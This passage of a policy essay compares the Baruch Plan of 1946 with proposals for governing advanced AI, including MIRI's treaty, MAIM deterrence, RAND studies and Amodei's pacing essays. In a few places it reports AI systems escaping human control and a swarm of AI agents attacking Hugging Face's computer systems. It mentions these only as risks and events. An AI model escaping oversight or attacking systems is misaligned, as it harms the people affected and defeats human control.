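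The American atomic monopoly was one of his examples. The United States could have tried to make it permanent by attacking or threatening any country that started a bomb programme, as Russell and von Neumann wanted. Or it could have offered its bombs in exchange for a strong world authority without a veto. It tried a version of the second option but gave up.

Bostrom listed reasons why people in that position might hold back. They may not want unlimited power, may follow moral rules, may doubt they would succeed, may disagree among themselves, and may dread the consequences. He thought these reasons would do much less to restrain an AI with its own goals.

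The American example is weak evidence about human restraint because the country's atomic advantage was not decisive, as Harmon's committee found in 1949, and because Truman's strongest objection was to killing women and children. Neither reason would restrain a government that could use AI to disarm its rivals quickly and without bloodshed. The objection that nobody had agreed to be ruled by that government would remain, but Truman did not stress that objection.

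### Lessons about officials

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study of the Baruch Plan with AI in mind, and most of their lessons concern how officials behave. They found that radical plans can become official policy if a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has failed, and both conditions held in 1946.

Hard-headed officials can help a plan for international control a lot because they hold powerful positions, but they also drop it quickly. Some backed atomic control because it was popular, or because failed talks would let them blame Moscow. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy in the State Department and away from Congress. Today's supporters of limits on AI probably have equally mixed motives, so it makes sense to ask what each would give up to get an agreement.

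Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that a preventive strike can gain support. They think Washington might have considered a strike more seriously if it had been more alarmed about Soviet progress and had known where the Soviet atomic plants were. Groves's mistaken belief that the Soviets needed twenty years to build a bomb may therefore have helped keep the peace. This complicates the usual advice that governments should watch rival AI projects closely, because the same information could be used to support a treaty or to choose targets for a strike.

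The Baruch Plan is only one case, and a single shock might have changed the result, for example if Stalin had died in 1945. How people reasoned at the time is therefore a better source of lessons than how things turned out. The same caution applies to the argument that international control of AI must fail because the Baruch Plan did.

### A Baruch Plan for AI

The closest imitation is the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, an Italian nonprofit that Rufo Guerreschi runs. His *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"* (2024) blamed the failure of 1946 on the need to satisfy all five countries with a veto, and proposed a more democratic way of making the treaty, which he thought would also be faster.

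The veto is a doubtful explanation. It allowed the Soviet Union to block the plan in the Security Council, but Stalin could have refused to sign a treaty under any voting rule. Guerreschi also calls the Soviet proposal similar to the American one, but it reversed the order of the steps, which was much of what the two governments disagreed about.

Guerreschi wants a treaty led by the United States and China, but the coalition has so far concentrated on Washington. He names J. D. Vance, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Steve Bannon among the people the coalition hopes will persuade President Trump. In a 356-page memo, he argues that the treaty would prevent both superintelligence and a global dictatorship. By autumn 2026 the coalition had held a round table in Washington and claimed working channels to four of the twelve "power brokers" on its list, according to Manifund's *Coalition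 for a Baruch Plan for AI*.

Truman also began with domestic politics when he chose Baruch to reassure Congress. The choice helped the plan at home, but Baruch did not want to change his terms. The comparison fails in a more important way, because Truman had an atomic monopoly to offer. An American president could not offer China anything comparable today, since Chinese companies already build advanced AI.

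### Treaties with force behind them

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to stop all development of superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody knows how to control such a system and that it would probably kill everyone, whoever built it. They want an international authority to monitor advanced AI chips, and they suggest that monitoring start with anyone who owns more than eight of the best chips of 2024. If a country refused to stop, they argue, the others should be ready to destroy its data centre, even if that country had nuclear weapons.

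The AI ban that Yudkowsky and Soares describe resembles Russell's ultimatum, since a country that rejects control may be bombed. But Russell wanted an American-led alliance to threaten its main rival, while Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the main rivals agreeing first and then threatening any country that has not joined. The ban would also apply to the countries making the threat, so an American president who signed it would have to shut down American projects.

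Those differences weaken the charge of unfairness considerably, at least between the great powers. They weaken it less for a small country that had no part in writing the treaty and faces an air strike for staying outside it. Baruch's punishments applied only to countries that had joined, so Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to Russell on this point.

Their colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the size of AI training runs, track chips, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. The draft also provides for force as a last resort. In a longer version from 2025, Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up the American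 lead and hurt industry and financial markets, and that verification might leak sensitive information, but they think racing is riskier.

Stimson's plan of September 1945 is the 1940s proposal closest to the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. Under his plan, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would have stopped work on the bomb together. The United States never made that offer, so we cannot learn from it whether such an offer would work. Scher and colleagues would verify much more than Stimson planned to, and they say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

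Whether a ban should apply to the country proposing it depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. An American bomb did not threaten Americans much while it sat in storage, so a government that mainly feared a Soviet bomb could reasonably want to keep its own. Someone who mainly fears that China will use AI to dominate others could likewise reasonably want the United States to keep its own AI. But if the danger is that people will lose control of the AI, exempting the leading country leaves that danger in place.

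### Attacking a rival's project

Other writers expect governments to threaten one another's AI projects without any treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that bid for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage its projects, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. The three writers thought the threat of sabotage would deter such bids.

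Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles the proposal in Groves's memorandum of January 1946, except that Groves expected only the United States to be able to destroy a rival's programme, while under MAIM each power could threaten to sabotage the others' AI projects. A cyberattack might also kill nobody, whereas an atomic attack on Soviet industry would have killed people.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to MAIM, treats these threats as threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead. "Preventive war" is a fair description of bombing data centres, because the attacker would be acting on a forecast of what the other country might later be able to do. It is too strong for a computer virus that ruins a training run, although the victim might not see much difference.

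The RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examined when leaders might order such an attack. According to the newsletter Import AI's account of the study, the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. An adviser who tells a president that AI will transform the world may therefore be right and still make an attack more likely. Einstein had the same worry about Russell's article in 1947.

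The earlier comparison between attacking and waiting shows why belief matters so much. Judged by expected deaths alone, an attack was justified only if it reduced the chance of the later disaster by more than L1/L2, the loss from attacking divided by the loss from the disaster. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, a small reduction would be enough.

| Expected deaths from attacking | The attack must reduce the chance of disaster by more than |
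|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 percentage points |
| 50 million | 0.6 percentage points |
| 500 million | 6 percentage points |
| 2 billion | 25 percentage points |

Someone could use this reasoning to justify a nuclear war that killed 500 million people because it lowered the risk of extinction from 30 per cent to 20. Nobody can measure that risk well enough to know whether an attack would raise or lower it, or whether the change would be as large as ten points. An attacked country might rebuild in hidden sites and rush, taking fewer precautions, which would make extinction more likely.

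Anderson and Burnham avoided estimating the chance of war by treating it as certain. A writer on AI can do the same by assuming that any superintelligence will kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for something close to that, but many other experts think the chance is much lower, and the arithmetic doesn't help decide who is right.

RAND has also published a more patient strategy, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). It addresses the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Frelinger and Mueller think countries race because each expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry, they want to make the United States resilient enough that neither side gains much by attacking.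 Brodie made a similar argument about retaliation in 1945. However, resilience against China would not protect the United States from an AI of its own that escaped control.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Zaidi and Dafoe themselves list many of the differences between atomic weapons and AI. Some of these make an agreement harder, and others mainly make force less useful.

In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the plants, so Truman could offer to hand them over. Private companies develop most of today's advanced AI, and they compete with one another as well as with China. The government would have to restrain them before it could promise other countries anything. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American employees of these companies who signed a July petition accepted that no laboratory was in a position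 to slow down alone.

The wartime allies kept the design of the bomb secret, though Soviet spies got a good deal of it. AI research has been much more public and international, so no country has a monopoly like the one the United States held until the Soviet test of August 1949. Bombing could destroy data centres, but thousands of people in many countries would still know how to train a model. An attack is therefore probably less likely to prevent a later danger than an attack on the Soviet bomb programme would have been in 1946.

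AI models are hard to count because they are files, which anyone who has them can copy. Treaty drafters have therefore proposed controlling chips, much as the consultants of 1946 proposed controlling uranium. Advanced chips are physical objects, and large numbers of them need big buildings and a lot of electricity. But uranium had few uses apart from bombs and power, while the chips used for AI also run search engines and medical research, so controlling them would disrupt far more of the economy.

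A limit on computing power could also become outdated. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, a project would need only about 3 per cent as much after five years, and a once-strict limit would allow almost anything. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new methods could weaken their agreement, which helps explain why they also want to restrict research. However, inspectors would find banned research much harder to detect than a banned uranium mine.

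The monitoring trade-off may be milder for AI than it was for atomic weapons in the 1940s. Governments already know roughly where many large data centres are, so inspecting them would reveal fewer new targets than a survey of Soviet mines would have done. The secrets at risk would mostly be in the software. A device that recorded how much computing a chip had done, without copying the model, might protect them, much as a sensor at a Soviet missile factory protected the design of permitted missiles.

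Everyone could see what the atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima, but AI has had no agreed demonstration of its danger, and people still disagree about whether it could cause a disaster on that scale, let alone human extinction. Soares describes experts as divided between those who put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and those who put it above 90 per cent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted this remark in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

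The closest thing to a demonstration so far came in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems at the company Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic harm.

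A clearer disaster would not necessarily produce an agreement. The bombing of Hiroshima persuaded many Americans that they needed international control, but two weeks after the bombing Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. A frightening display of what AI can do might persuade some governments to stop and others to try to catch up.

Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security. Two equally armed rivals could eventually live with the bomb because neither gained much by pulling ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. If being further ahead in AI always helps, each side has a reason to keep racing, and a small lead might grow into a large one. This weakens the case for relying on deterrence as Brodie did. It may also make an agreement harder, since a country could gain more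 by cheating on AI for a year than by hiding a few bombs.

The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1947, but China and Russia could use theirs to answer an attack on their data centres. A government could therefore issue an ultimatum like Russell's original one to another great power only if it were willing to risk nuclear war. Force would remain usable mainly against countries that cannot retaliate, so a treaty that promises equal punishment would in practice threaten weak countries much more than strong ones.

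Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that the great powers of 2021 had more in common and less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1946. This would make an agreement easier to reach, although having just won a war together did not help the United States and the Soviet Union much in reaching one.

### Two readings of the history

People who want China to help write any agreement on AI can cite the Baruch Plan as a warning. The United States wrote the terms, and the Soviet Union refused them. On this reading, imposed terms fail, so anyone who wants limits on AI should negotiate them with rivals from the start.

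Stalin would probably have refused fair terms too, so the plan's failure is not good evidence against unfair ones. Imposed terms have also sometimes lasted, as in Germany and Japan after 1945, but only after a total defeat, which nobody could inflict on China without intolerable losses.

The opposite reading is that the United States had a few years in which force might have worked, but it waited for Soviet consent and got an arms race. Someone who thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years might conclude that enforcing a ban now is better than negotiating until it is too late.

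This reading is right about the harm of delay but wrong on two points. An attack in the 1940s would probably have postponed the Soviet bomb without preventing it. The United States also kept building its own atomic weapons during the talks rather than simply waiting.

Both readings therefore leave out Stimson's proposal that the leading country stop development and ask its rivals to stop too. That would have carried a real risk of Soviet cheating, and a similar offer on AI would carry a risk of Chinese cheating. But neither an imposed treaty nor an arms race would show whether such an offer could work.

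For advanced AI, the stakes may matter more than the history. The nuclear arms race was dangerous, but nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and governments had decades to make accidents less likely. There might not be that much time in a race to superintelligence if it could end in a permanent loss of control. Root (2026) used game theory to study this difference in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He found that risks that build up and threaten everyone, such as an AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of AGI, provided the players believe in those risks.

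### Proposals in late 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

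The statement resembles the atomic scientists' campaign of 1945, in which the people who had built the technology asked their own government to seek limits on it. Only about 4 per cent of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by the evening the statement appeared, according to figures quoted by Mowshowitz. But the signatories included several chief scientists, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Altman, who runs OpenAI, told reporters that his company had helped to shape the wording.

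*Pacing the Frontier* asks for an international effort but does not say which countries should take part or who should write the rules. It contains no terms for China to accept or reject, which leaves room for countries to draft them together, although the request went only to the US government.

Amodei signed the statement and then went further in a September essay, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing could give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for others.

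Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. He opposes a pause because he thinks it is neither feasible nor desirable, and because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips.

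The American part of this plan is fairer than the Baruch Plan, since American companies would accept limits before China gave up anything. The international part has some of the same faults. China would have little part in drafting the standards, which democratic countries would settle among themselves before taking them to China. China would also agree to slow down while the United States kept its lead and its chips. Skobeltsyn and Wallace objected to the Baruch Plan for very similar reasons.

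The chip restrictions have a precedent in Groves's attempt to buy up the world's uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in December 1945 he claimed control of 97 per cent of world output. This was partly why he expected a long monopoly, but he was wrong because the Soviet Union found enough ore elsewhere. Chip controls may hold for longer, since very few companies can make the most advanced chips, but they also give China a strong reason to develop its own chips.

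Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, accepts in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Stalin's response in the 1940s suggests that China would spend whatever it took to catch up, though this is only one example. Amodei could answer that a Chinese lead would be worse, but Bauschard replies that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it.

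In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. It warned that advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. If China's leaders believe this, they see a shared danger, as Stalin apparently did not.

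A government may not act on a warning printed in a party journal, and such an essay is not an offer to negotiate. Malenkov's colleagues soon made him retract his 1954 warning about the end of civilisation, though they later joined the talks that created the International Atomic Energy Agency. Something similar could happen with AI, but American officials would have to ask Beijing what it wanted from an agreement.

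They had little encouragement to do so that autumn. At the end of September, leaders of six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. A few days later, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported that the president had turned down working with China, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

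The MIRI draft gives China the largest role, as joint leader of the coalition, but researchers at an American institute wrote it, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has adopted it. Amodei noted with approval that after the summit the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That is a much smaller step, but it is the only practical one between the two governments.
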